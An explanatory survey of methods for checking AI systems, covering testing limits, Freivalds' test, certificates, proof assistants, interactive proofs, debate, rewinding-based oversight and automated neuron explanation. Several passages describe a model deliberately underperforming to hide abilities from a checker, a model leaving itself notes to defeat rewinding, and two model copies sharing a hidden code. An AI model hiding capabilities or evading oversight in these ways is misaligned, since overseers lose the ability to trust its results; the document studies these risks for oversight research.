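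The result about self-modification holds under its conditions, but the conclusion about towers doesn't follow, mainly because the argument applies a result about a whole class of programs to one member of that class. No method can certify every possible supervisor, but a developer only needs to certify the one she has installed. Gumbau Mezquita himself accepts that checking a single fixed, finite system is possible in principle.

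The claim that a supervisor must be a general AI is also doubtful. Nearly every programming language is Turing-complete, but nobody thinks this makes the software that runs it intelligent. Turing-completeness also doesn't imply self-modification, which the proof assumes separately. Developers can keep a supervisor's parameters fixed.

A supervisor can also require the system to supply a proof that each action is safe, and then check only the proof. Programmers call this proof-carrying code. Gumbau Mezquita agrees that the checking stays fast, but objects that the system couldn't take safe actions whose proofs are too long. That is a real drawback, but it doesn't create a regress. Other proof methods also let a weak checker rely on a much stronger system.

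He also replies to Melo and colleagues that, although finite hardware makes each version of an AI checkable, a system that keeps changing needs a guarantee covering every finite configuration it might enter. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can determine, for every statement of first-order logic, whether the statement holds in all finite structures. But this theorem is also about arbitrary statements, and a developer who permits only changes that keep the system within a family already proved safe never has to decide whether an arbitrary statement holds.

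If a system can change itself without restriction, no procedure can separate all the safe changes from the unsafe ones in advance. So developers have to limit the changes, reject some safe ones, or stop the system and check each new version.

### What a checker can tell apart

Testing also has limits unrelated to undecidability. If testers always try the inputs 0 to 100, a program that misbehaves only on inputs above 100 will pass. Choosing inputs at random makes this harder, but is unlikely to reveal rare faults. A program that misbehaves on 1% of inputs has about a 5% chance of passing 300 random tests, while one that misbehaves on one input in a million has a 99.97% chance.

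In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, also a single-author preprint, Ahmed Mahran asks how much a test could show even if it covered every input. He describes each person or model by the inputs it can tell apart. Inputs that look the same to it form a group, and the groups form a *partition* of all the inputs. A target is at least as sharp as its checker if it tells apart every pair of inputs that the checker does. Mahran's one axiom is that replies depend on an input only through what the person or model perceives, so a target must give the same reply to any two inputs it can't tell apart.

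A simple example has four inputs, each a worked solution to a problem, with a final answer of 3 or 8 and reasoning that is either valid or flawed. Someone who reads only the answers partitions the solutions into two groups, those ending in 3 and those ending in 8. Someone who also reads the reasoning has four groups of one solution each. In what Mahran calls the *echo test*, the checker sends a solution and accepts any reply it can't distinguish from the one it sent. Suppose the target always replies with a solution that has valid reasoning and the same answer.

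| Solution sent | Target's reply | Checker that reads only answers | Checker that also reads reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, valid | 3, valid | Pass | Pass |
| 3, flawed | 3, valid | Pass | Fail |
| 8, valid | 8, valid | Pass | Pass |
| 8, flawed | 8, valid | Pass | Fail |

A target that reads the reasoning can produce these replies by ignoring it. The checker that reads only answers will pass it every time and can't distinguish it from a target that can't follow reasoning at all, so a more capable target can appear only as capable as its checker.

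A checker can detect a target that draws fewer distinctions than it does. If the target reads only answers, it can't tell apart the two solutions ending in 3, so it must give both the same reply. A checker that also reads the reasoning won't accept the same reply for both, so the target fails at least once if the checker tries both solutions. Catching every such shortfall requires trying every input.

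Passing therefore shows only the minimum that the target can tell apart. When the checker reads only answers, a pass shows that the target can tell 3 from 8, but not whether it can tell good reasoning from bad. Failing doesn't establish a maximum, because a target might fail deliberately. The two failures in the table could come from a target that can't follow reasoning or from one that is hiding that it can. An investigator who took every failure as a sign of concealment would accuse honest weak models and miss a target that had matched its checker exactly.

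Safety claims often need an upper limit on what a system can do. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) contrasts mainstream AI research, which demonstrates what a system can do, with alignment research, which must provide evidence that hazardous behaviour is absent. Mahran concludes that anyone who argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks a dangerous ability must assume the model cooperated with the test.

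Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart had already argued in 2024 that tests give only lower bounds on a model's abilities, because testers might not have tried hard enough to bring those abilities out. Mahran adds that the checker's own limits would remain however hard the testers tried. In a related result from statistics, David Blackwell showed in 1953 that one experiment is at least as informative as another for every decision if and only if adding noise to the first experiment's results can reproduce the second's.

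Mahran's proofs are short, so how far they apply to real models depends mostly on their assumptions. He assumes that targets keep no memory from one input to the next and that every group contains at least one reply the target could give. He also assumes that a target either can or can't tell two inputs apart, although real models do this by degrees. If a target chooses its replies at random, its chance of passing on both of two inputs it can't tell apart is at most one in four, and less than one in a thousand if the checker tries each input five times.

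The result about hiding shows that a suitable set of replies exists, but it doesn't show that a model could find them or would tend to give them. Finding them would require information about what the checker can tell apart. Passing a test is also weak evidence of understanding, since a program that copies its input passes every echo test.

Investigators can also get around the limit by altering the model they are testing. Mahran cites experiments in which Tice and colleagues added random noise to the parameters of models that had been told to underperform. The models' scores rose significantly in all 17 combinations of model and test, probably because the noise disrupted the underperformance before it destroyed the models' ability to do the tasks.

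### Adding checkers, and why the chain lacks a foundation

Suppose another checker reads the reasoning but not the answers. It can tell valid solutions from flawed ones but can't tell 3 from 8. Neither it nor the checker that reads only answers is sharper than the other, but together they can tell all four solutions apart. Ten more checkers that read only answers would add nothing. Mahran proves that an added checker increases what a group can tell apart exactly when it separates some pair of inputs that no existing member separates. Software testers use a similar rule. Harrold, Gupta and Soffa published a method in 1993 for dropping tests that cover only what the remaining tests already cover. Mahran's result doesn't account for random errors, which several similar checkers can reduce by voting.

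Suppose an AI system being checked controls what it writes about its reasoning, but not a log of its actions. If the checker compares the two, the system can misrepresent only what the log doesn't show. A more detailed log therefore adds independent evidence, while a longer explanation from the system does not. Similarly, a tool that reads a model's activations can prove that the model distinguishes two inputs, but if the tool discards some of the information in those activations, it can't prove that the model treats the inputs the same.

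The four inputs also illustrate Mahran's point that even a finite chain of checkers can lack a foundation. A chain that starts with a checker who can't tell any of the inputs apart can improve at most three times before it reaches one who can tell them all apart. That last checker might be perfect, but none of the others can confirm its verdicts on the differences that only it can see.

Mahran holds that any standard for judging a checker must belong to some person or model with its own limits. This underestimates what people can know about something because they made it. A programmer who hides a bug to test a reviewer, for example, knows where the bug is. Similarly, if someone breaks one step in a copy of a valid solution and labels both versions, a checker that reads only answers can use the labels to score another checker's judgements about reasoning. In Mahran's terms, the labels are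 an extra source of evidence that the models under test don't control.

### Three meanings of "unverifiable"

When people call an AI system unverifiable, they may mean that the question is undecidable in general, that answering it would take too much computation, or that a particular checker can't determine the answer.

Undecidability in Rice's sense requires unlimited memory. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, can imitate any Turing machine if it can write unlimited intermediate text. But *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) shows that the amount of text it can use at once limits it as memory limits an ordinary computer. Deployed systems have finite memory, so undecidability isn't the real obstacle to certifying any one of them.

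The main obstacle to checking a network on every possible input is usually the amount of computation required. Melo and colleagues note that if the input has a fixed length of *L* bits, testers could in principle try all 2ᴸ inputs. For 300 bits, which is less than 40 characters of plain text, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ inputs, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe.

Methods cleverer than trying every input also have limits. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, studied transformers that read a text and accept or reject it, and asked whether a given transformer accepts any text at all. The question is undecidable for an idealised class whose numerical precision can grow with the length of the text. With a fixed number of bits, as in real hardware, an algorithm can always find the answer, but in the worst case its running time grows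 exponentially with the size of the problem. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) proves that for another simplified class, deciding whether two transformers accept exactly the same texts can take an exponential amount of memory. *The Alignment Trap* (2025), a preprint whose claims need independent checking, argues on cryptographic grounds that some systems could contain flaws that take an extremely large amount of computation to detect.

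Worst-case results don't show that any particular model is hard to check, and Sälzer and colleagues point out that methods that sometimes give no answer are still possible. But *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) reports only a few known works on verifying transformers, so developers can't yet rely on such methods for large models.

Extra computing power doesn't help when the relevant difference is missing from what the checker is given. A checker that reads only final answers will never find flawed reasoning, however many solutions it marks, but one that reads the working might find a flaw in the first solution.

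## Proof methods that let a weak checker rely on an untrusted model

Checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it. In those cases, a short program can check the work of a far more capable model, whether or not the model is honest.

### Checking a product without redoing it

The simplest example is checking the product of two matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Language models spend most of their computation multiplying matrices. Suppose a user asks somebody else's computer to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices, A and B, and gets back a matrix C. Checking C by redoing the work with the standard method would take about *n*³ multiplications. In 1977, Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test that requires much less computation, which *Efficiently Correcting Matrix Products* (2016) calls one of the most popular examples of the power of randomization.

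Once she has C, the user makes a list *r* of *n* digits, tossing a coin to choose 0 or 1 for each. She multiplies B by *r*, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C multiplied by *r*. Each of these three products takes about *n*² multiplications. If C is correct, the two results always agree, so any difference proves that C is wrong.

For instance, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the computer returns 51 instead of 50. There are four possible lists:

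| Random list *r* | A times (B times *r*) | C times *r* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Pass |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Pass |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Fail |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Fail |

Two of the four lists expose the error, and for matrices of any size, at least half of the possible lists expose a wrong C. If C is wrong, it differs from the true product in at least one entry, say in column *j*. Changing the *j*th digit of *r* from 0 to 1 while keeping the other digits fixed changes the difference between the two results, so they can't agree for both values of that digit. A wrong C therefore passes one trial with a probability of at most 1/2, and twenty trials with fresh coin tosses with a probability of at most 1 in 1,048,576. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, twenty trials take about six billion multiplications, while recomputing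 the product takes a trillion.

The user must toss the coins after she receives C. If the other computer had *r* = (1, 0) in advance, it could pass the check with any numbers in the second column of C.

This guarantee applies to the particular answer the user has in hand, regardless of the computer's track record. It depends on the coin tosses being random and her arithmetic being correct. People can also check the guarantee itself. *Symbolic Execution for Randomized Programs* (2022) uses Freivalds' test as a case study for a method of verifying the error rates of randomized programs.

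*Maverick* (2026) applies the test to language-model computations that users run on other people's machines. It draws the entries of *r* from a large set of numbers instead of just 0 and 1, which makes a wrong product very unlikely to pass even a single run of the test. But the test saves no work when one of the two matrices is a single column, because checking the product then takes as much work as computing it. This is a serious restriction because a model writing one word at a time for one user does mostly this kind of multiplication. Even where the test saves work, it shows only that the machine multiplied A and B correctly, not that the model gives good advice.

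### Certificates and program checkers

A *certificate* is extra information, supplied with an answer, that lets a simple procedure confirm the answer. Suppose a model reports that the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6. It can supply the numbers −1 and 3 as a certificate, because 84 × (−1) + 30 × 3 = 6. The user checks this equation and confirms that 6 divides both 84 and 30. Any number that divides both must also divide the left side of the equation, and therefore 6, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. The user doesn't need to know how the model found −1 and 3, and the same few operations work for numbers with hundreds of digits.

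*A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) compares a certificate to a proof in a book, which a reader can verify without asking the author anything. Many answers have no known certificate of this kind. If a model claims that a van can visit 50 towns in under 2,000 km, the route is a certificate, but nobody knows a method that always yields a short certificate when no such route exists.

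In 1989, Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan proposed checking a program's answer by running the same program on further inputs. Their *program checker* must, with high probability, approve the answer if the program is right on every input and report a fault if this particular answer is wrong. If the program is right on this input but wrong on others, either verdict is acceptable.

One of their examples concerns two diagrams of networks, each made of numbered dots joined by lines. The program claims that the diagrams show different networks, rather than one network with its dots renumbered. To test this, the checker secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the diagrams, renumbers its dots at random, and asks the program whether the new diagram shows the same network as the first diagram. If the two networks differ, a correct program will answer yes exactly when the checker chose the first diagram.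 If they are the same, the new diagram gives no information about which one the checker chose, so the program's answer matches the coin only half the time, and twenty rounds will almost certainly expose the false claim.

Asking a program about its own answer isn't circular here, unlike the self-verification that Barnett criticised, because the checker hides which diagram it renumbered. The checker can confirm that the diagrams differ by more than their numbering even if it has no quick way to compare them itself. The method only works for problems with a suitable mathematical structure. Nobody knows how to scramble a request for legal advice, for example, so that the right answer changes predictably.

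### Proof assistants

For mathematical claims, and for many claims about software, the certificate can be a formal proof. A proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, is a program for writing definitions, statements and proofs in an exact language. A small part of it, the *kernel*, accepts a proof only if every step follows from a fixed list of logical rules. The rest of the software may search for proofs by any method, including asking a language model. Because the kernel checks the finished proof, mistakes in the search waste time but can't get a false statement accepted, as long as the kernel works.

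The user has to trust the kernel, the machine that runs it and the statement being proved, and also has to check which axioms the proof assumes, because an author can add a false one.

Kernels can have bugs. The blog post *Automation and Validation* argues that this is unlikely to matter, because people have put hundreds of PhD-years of work into Rocq, and a false result would get through only if the model's faulty proof happened to exploit an unknown bug. This argument is less reassuring when a model is trained with a reward for each proof the kernel accepts, because the model may make millions of attempts, and training would reinforce any that exploited a bug.

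According to the post, proving the wrong thing is a much more likely failure. Its author once looked into collision-avoidance software while doing some work for Amazon's drone programme. Engineers had formally verified the software, but the guarantee assumed, among other things, that two objects were flying at exactly constant velocity and exactly the same altitude.

### When the tool itself is suspect

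A user who reads the kernel's source code still relies on the compiler that turned it into a working program. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a compiler with a hidden alteration that added a secret way in whenever it compiled the program that checks users' passwords.

Anyone reading the compiler's source code would have noticed the first alteration, so Thompson added a second. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates and use the existing version to build the next one. Thompson's compiler detected when it was compiling its own source code and put both alterations into the new version. He could then delete them from the source code, and each new version would still contain them.

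Thompson concluded that checking source code, however thoroughly, cannot protect people from untrusted code, and that trusting the people who wrote the code may be more important. He added that he could have altered any program that handles other programs, or even the lowest-level instructions built into hardware, where such alterations are harder to detect. The Rust compiler that Sumner relied on for Bun is itself written in Rust.

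In his 2009 doctoral dissertation, David A. Wheeler described *diverse double-compiling*, which uses a second compiler from a different origin to test whether a suspect compiler matches its published source code.

1. The tester uses the second compiler to translate the suspect's source code. The result should behave as the source code specifies, although its machine code will look different from the suspect's, because a different compiler produced it.
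2. She then uses this result to translate the same source code again.
3. She compares the final program with the suspect. If the suspect is an honest product of that source code, the two should match bit for bit, because two programs with the same behaviour have translated the same text.

A hidden alteration in the suspect compiler would show up as a difference, unless the second compiler contained a matching one. The second compiler only has to translate this one piece of source code correctly, so it doesn't have to be trustworthy in general. Wheeler's method replaces trust in one compiler with the assumption that the two don't contain matching alterations. It requires compilers that always produce the same output from the same input, and after a match somebody still has to check the source code for faults.

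Language models have no such source code, so this test can't be applied to them directly. Two models from different companies would not match bit for bit even if both were harmless, so comparing them shows only how often they agree.

### Interactive proofs

A checker can often confirm more by asking questions than by reading a fixed certificate. In an *interactive proof*, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985, a weak *verifier* questions a powerful, untrusted *prover*. Such a proof must have *completeness*, meaning that an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true claim of the relevant kind, and *soundness*, meaning that any prover, however powerful, has at most a small probability of convincing the verifier of a false one.

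The *sumcheck protocol*, a building block of many interactive proofs, shows how asking questions helps a verifier. For example, the formula *x* + 2*y* + 3*xy* has four cases in which *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1, and its values in those cases add up to 0 + 1 + 2 + 6 = 9. With 30 variables there would be about a billion cases, too many for the verifier to add up, so it asks a prover for the total and tests the answer in rounds.

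1. The prover reports a total of 9. It also sends the formula that remains after adding up over *y*, which is 5*x* + 2. The verifier checks that this formula's values at *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, which are 2 and 7, add up to 9.
2. The verifier picks a random value for *x*, say 4, for which the formula gives 22. The prover must now show that the original formula with *x* = 4 adds up to 22 over *y*. It sends 14*y* + 4, whose values at 0 and 1 are 4 and 18.
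3. The verifier picks a random value for *y*, say 3, for which the new formula gives 46. It then works out the original formula for *x* = 4 and *y* = 3, and gets 4 + 6 + 36 = 46.

A prover that claimed a total of 10 would have to send a false formula in the first round, such as 6*x* + 2. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so the false formula and the true one will almost certainly give different values at the verifier's randomly chosen number. Here the false formula gives 26 instead of 22, so the prover has to defend another false claim in the next round. In the last round the verifier computes the value itself. With 30 variables, it would check 30 short formulas instead of a billion cases. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) presents proofs of the protocol's security properties in Isabelle, so readers don't have to rely on an informal argument.

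Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs exist for every problem in a very large class called PSPACE, a result that *State of the Art Report* (2023) dates to 1992. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, however long the computation takes. But his method needs an exact mathematical description of the problem, and a question such as whether a contract is fair doesn't have one.

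The verifier also has to carry out its checks correctly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the classical theory assumes it always does, and considers a human verifier who makes mistakes. Extra rounds help her only to the extent that her mistakes are independent across rounds. If she misunderstands a legal term in one round, she will probably misunderstand it in the next.

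### Models that learn to prove their answers

Completeness guarantees that some honest prover can convince the verifier, but a trained model may find the right answer without being able to prove it. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes training models both to answer correctly and to prove their answers. In the paper's example, a student gets the answer 42 from a model that scores 90% on algebra tests. That score is an average, so it doesn't show whether this answer is correct. If the model can also convince a sound verifier, the student has evidence that this particular answer is correct.

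A model is *self-proving* to the degree that it produces answers and convinces the verifier that they are correct. If it succeeds on 95% of typical questions, and the verifier accepts a wrong answer at most 1% of the time, then at least 94% of the model's answers to such questions are correct. The 95% is an average over typical questions, so the model may succeed less often on unusual ones and leave the user without an accepted answer. The 1% limit holds for every question and every prover, so even on unusual questions the verifier has at most a 1% chance of accepting a wrong answer.

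Amit and colleagues trained a small model to compute greatest common divisors and prove its answers to a verifier. One of their two training methods shows a model examples of successful exchanges with the verifier. The other lets the model generate its own exchanges and reinforces those the verifier accepts.

Amit and colleagues call the verifier the "anchor of trust", and want a person to write it and prove it sound. If no prover can fool the verifier, training a model against it can't teach the model to fool it. Software tests lack this guarantee, so training against them may reward code that passes without working correctly. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) studies verifiers that are themselves trained networks. These could handle tasks for which nobody can write a verifier by hand, but users would need another reason to believe the verifiers are sound.

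### Debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having a person judge a debate between two AI models. The models answer a question and take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which of them gave the more true and useful information. Training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser.

A debate follows a single line of argument. "AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, the judge can decide without comparing every feature of the two places.

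Longer arguments require the debaters to split a claim into parts. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 prime numbers up to 100, when there are really 25. She has to state how many lie in each half of the range, and her two figures must add up to 26, so at least one is false. If she claims 15 up to 50 and 11 above it, Bob disputes the upper half, which contains only 10. Alice then has to split that half the same way. After about seven splits they are arguing about a single number, and Alice has to claim, for instance, that 99 is prime. The judge only has to check Alice's additions and see that 99 = 9 × 11, without counting the primes himself. About 1,000 splits would be enough even for a count of all the primes with up to 300 digits.

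Irving and colleagues prove that debate can settle any problem in PSPACE with a judge whose work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Unlike Shamir's theorem, their result still holds when the judge consults a source that has no mathematical description, such as a human expert. But the proof assumes that each debater always makes the best possible move, which can take unlimited computing power. Alice can win with a false count if Bob can't tell which half of the range contains the error.

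They present the theorem as an analogy for debates between real models, and they say the approach depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, a claim that experiments must test. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two equally able models, one of them truthful, and that this may be unrealistic. If both debaters are copies of one model and share an error, neither will challenge it, and the judge will have no dispute over it to examine.

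### A flaw that neither debater can find

Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, described another difficulty in 2020, now known as the *obfuscated arguments problem*. A dishonest debater can sometimes split a false claim into smaller claims so that nobody can find the false one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a huge number that is the product of two large primes. Alice claims that the number is itself prime. She divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Bob knows from a quick test that the number isn't prime, so at least one of her claims must be false. But to show which one, he would have to find a factor, and nobody knows a fast way to do that on an ordinary computer. He picks a range, almost certainly the wrong one, and loses the debate even though he was right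 that the number isn't prime.

Alice doesn't know where the factors are either, so she can win without being cleverer than Bob. Here, lying is much easier than refuting the lie. An earlier form of debate avoided the problem by making debaters write out their whole argument in a form people could judge, but this gives up most of the savings that splitting offers.

In the newer protocol, *prover-estimator debate*, Bob estimates the probability that each of Alice's subclaims is true, instead of choosing which part to attack. Alice then picks a subclaim to pursue and states whether his probability for it is too high, too low or about right. If she correctly identifies the direction of his error, she earns a reward proportional to the size of the error. They repeat this on the chosen subclaim, and human judgement settles the last round.

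Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% probability of being true. The one Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw among ten more subclaims in the next round, he is off by about 1 point. Alice earns very little because she doesn't know where the error is and so can't point to it.

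An honest Alice, on the other hand, needs an argument that Bob can't defeat by casting a little doubt on every part. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call such an argument *stable* and measure it with a number ρ. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion can be wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. Their example is the claim that most studies find a drug effective. If two-thirds of them do, critics would have to overturn a quarter of the favourable studies to remove the majority, which gives ρ = 4. By contrast, a chain of 100 steps that all have to hold has ρ = 100, because if each step fails 1% of the time and no two fail together, the conclusion always fails.

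Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice wins on average, whatever Bob does, if she can answer every question that arises and her argument is stable. They also prove that for any dishonest Alice, even one whose argument is unstable, some Bob can hold down her average reward with a moderate amount of extra computation. So the protocol rejects some correct arguments to avoid rewarding false ones. The bound on the extra computation grows with the number of subclaims Alice makes at a time. It contains a factor of about 4,000 for four subclaims and more than a billion for ten.

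An earlier preprint of their work defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in the main theorem. Anyone relying on that version would have had a guarantee that its proof did not support. Three of the authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version is dated July 2026.

### One prover, and the power to rewind it

Chen and colleagues try to do without the second debater. They treat human judgement as an *oracle*, a source that answers questions but whose workings the verifier can't inspect. A database or the web can also be an oracle. Other researchers had already proved that no efficient interactive proof covers every computation that uses an oracle. If the result depends on all the oracle's answers, the verifier may have to check every one.

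Chen and colleagues therefore consider *robust* computations, whose result stays the same if a small fraction of the oracle's answers change. Suppose a model reports that most of 10,000 customer reviews are favourable, and suppose the true result would stay the same if up to 1% of the judgements changed. If the model's report is false, more than 100 of the judgements behind it must be wrong. A person who checked 500 of the 10,000 judgements at random would have less than a 1% chance of missing all the wrong ones. Most of the mathematics in the paper deals with the fact that the questions put to the oracle may depend on its earlier answers, and the model could misreport those questions too.

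They argue that robustness is a natural requirement, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on every one of their answers isn't worth much. But the requirement excludes some important cases, including one of their own examples, a legal contract in which every passage must be correct. A single bad clause can ruin such a contract, so its correctness isn't robust in this sense. Asking several people about each clause doesn't help much, because in a contract with 1,000 clauses the answers about one clause are still only a thousandth of the total.

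The verifier can do better if it controls the computer that runs the model. It can save the model's state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask something else. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) builds a proof method on this ability. The model first computes a long encoded record of its whole computation, including what it records as the oracle's answers. The verifier asks for a few entries and rewinds the model before each request, so the model can't adapt its reply to earlier requests and can do no better than if it had fixed the whole record beforehand. The verifier tests whether the record is consistent, then compares some of the recorded answers with the oracle's real ones.

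The method was tested on images of handwritten digits. The oracle was a simple classifier that guesses a digit from six pixels, and the computation took a majority vote over up to 67 million of its guesses. The verifier typically needed only 76 guesses in total to confirm the result, with less than one chance in a trillion of accepting a false one. On the largest computations, the verifier took 12% as long as redoing the work, not counting a one-off preparation step, while the prover took about 60 times as long as redoing it.

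The proof shows how the classifier voted, but not which digit is in the image. In the debate experiment by Irving and colleagues that inspired this one, a classifier of this kind was right 59.4% of the time when given six random pixels. If the oracle is a person, the proof likewise shows what follows from that person's judgements, including the mistaken ones.

Guan and colleagues emphasise that the guarantee fails if the model can use storage that the verifier doesn't rewind. A model that can write to a file or message another model could leave itself a note about the earlier question. The method therefore suits a model in a sealed environment much better than an agent working on the internet. Outside auditors also can't use it if they can send questions to a company's model but can't restore its state. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (2026) develops single-prover proofs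 that need no exchange of questions, but these rely on a cryptographic assumption.

### The gap between the statement and what people want

Suppose a programmer asks a model for a sorting program and a formal proof that its output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement. She adds that the output must contain exactly the same items as the input, which rules out that program. The new program might still take a year to finish, or send a copy of the list to another computer, because her conditions don't cover either. She can add more, but no proof assistant can check whether her conditions are complete, because she has never written down everything she wants.

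Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, notes that checks comparing a program with its specification cannot catch an error in the specification itself. He argues that formal proof provides a judgement independent of the model that wrote the program, but only for the kinds of fault that the proof covers, and that people should keep authority over what the specification requires. This is easy enough when the specification fits on one page, but for a large system it may run to thousands of lines, and a busy team may ask a model to write it. Even if the proof is flawless, the team must then trust that model to have specified the right requirements.

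For some tasks, nobody can write an adequate statement. Chen and colleagues ask how people can supervise a model on a task they may understand only vaguely. Their methods help when people can recognise a good answer to each small question and know how the answers should combine, but not when people disagree about what a good outcome would be or wouldn't recognise one.

A proof also doesn't show why the model produced it. A certificate for a greatest common divisor is equally valid whether it comes from a harmless model or a scheming one. A user who only wants the answer therefore doesn't need to know the model's motives, but even a thousand valid certificates would give her little evidence about them.

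## Experiments in which one model explains parts of another and a third scores the explanation

Researchers can test an English description of part of a neural network, though they cannot formally prove it correct. To test the claim that a part responds to days of the week, for example, they can run the network on text that mentions Tuesday and measure what that part does. Since 2023, researchers have given AI models most of this work, including writing the description and predicting what should happen if it is true.

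### GPT-4 explains GPT-2

A *neuron* is one unit in a layer of a network. Its activation is a number that the network computes for each *token* (a word or word fragment) in a text. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller OpenAI model. The procedure has three steps.

1. Software runs GPT-2 XL on tens of thousands of short excerpts and records the neuron's activation on every token. GPT-4 receives a few of the excerpts that excite the neuron most, with the activations, and writes a short explanation.
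2. Another copy of GPT-4, the *simulator*, receives the explanation and some further text, but not the activations. It predicts how active the neuron will be on each token.
3. An ordinary program compares the predictions with the measured activations.

The result is the *simulation score*, the correlation between the predicted and measured activations. As an example with invented numbers, suppose we compare two explanations on the text "Meet me on Tuesday morning".

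| Token | Measured activation | Predicted from "days of the week" | Predicted from "words about time" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meet | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| me | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| on | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 8 | 10 | 5 |
| morning | 1 | 0 | 5 |

Each column has an average of 2. To score "days of the week", the program subtracts 2 from every number, multiplies each predicted difference by the measured difference in the same row, and adds up the products, which gives 4 + 4 + 2 + 48 + 2 = 60. It then divides this total by the square root of 46 × 80, where 46 and 80 are the sums of the squared differences in the two columns. The score is 60 ÷ 60.7, or about 0.99. The same calculation gives "words about time" a score of 0.67, although the neuron hardly responds to "morning". A perfect score is 1, and predictions unrelated to the measurements score about 0. The scale of the predictions doesn't affect the score,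 so a simulator that predicted 1 for "Tuesday" instead of 10 would also score 0.99.

Bills and colleagues published explanations for all 307,200 of these neurons in GPT-2 XL. OpenAI's summary of the work reports that over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. It describes most of the well-explained neurons as "not very interesting". GPT-4's explanations were also worse than human-written ones.

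A neuron could fit its explanation and still make no difference to what the model writes. Bills and colleagues therefore also tried *ablation scoring*, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of university course notes. While GPT-2 XL was running, Bills's team replaced the neuron's real activations with the simulator's predictions and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. They then repeated this with the neuron's average activation instead.

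ablation score = 1 − (change with predicted activations ÷ change with average activation)

The score is 1 if replacing the real activations with the predictions leaves the output unchanged, and 0 if it disturbs the output as much as replacing them with a constant would. This test takes a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, which they had found to be a reasonable substitute. They also confirmed that people tend to prefer the explanations that score higher.

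### Where the models could simply be agreeing

GPT-4 wrote the explanations and also made the predictions that scored them. This resembles Roxanne's fuel gauge, except that the measured activations come from running GPT-2 XL, and neither copy of GPT-4 can alter them. If both copies are wrong about a neuron in the same way, the predictions will tend not to match the measurements, and the score will fall.

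Shared associations can also hide ambiguity in an explanation. For example, "years between 2000 and 2003" can be read as including or excluding 2000 and 2003. If both copies of GPT-4 read a phrase in the same unusual way, the score can be high even though a human reader misunderstands the explanation. In the extreme case, the explanation would work as a code between the two copies. The comparison with human preferences was partly meant to guard against this.

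Using a simulator from a different developer should also help, since it is less likely to share the explainer's habits, but a weak simulator can predict activations poorly even from a good explanation. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3.5 as the simulator because OpenAI's service didn't supply the necessary token probabilities from GPT-4. With the paper's simplest prompt, explanations of random neurons scored about 0.12 on average whether GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 had written them. Perhaps the two explainers were equally poor at describing typical neurons, or perhaps GPT-3.5, as the simulator, couldn't make use of the better explanations. The scores alone don't distinguish these possibilities.

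The simulation score also measures correlation, whatever its cause. OpenAI acknowledges that a high-scoring explanation might therefore do very badly on unfamiliar kinds of text. Its example is a neuron that is active on full stops. The neuron might be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or counting sentences. The explanation "full stops" would predict its activity equally well in both cases, but somebody who wanted to change how the model writes would need to know which was true.

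### Huang's two tests

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of OpenAI's top-scoring explanations, all with simulation scores of at least 0.8. For each one, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the explanation and put them into sentences, and Huang and colleagues measured whether the neuron responded. They also searched a large body of text for phrases that excited the neuron, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these fitted the explanation. They checked the resulting test sentences by hand, found over 95% valid and removed the rest.

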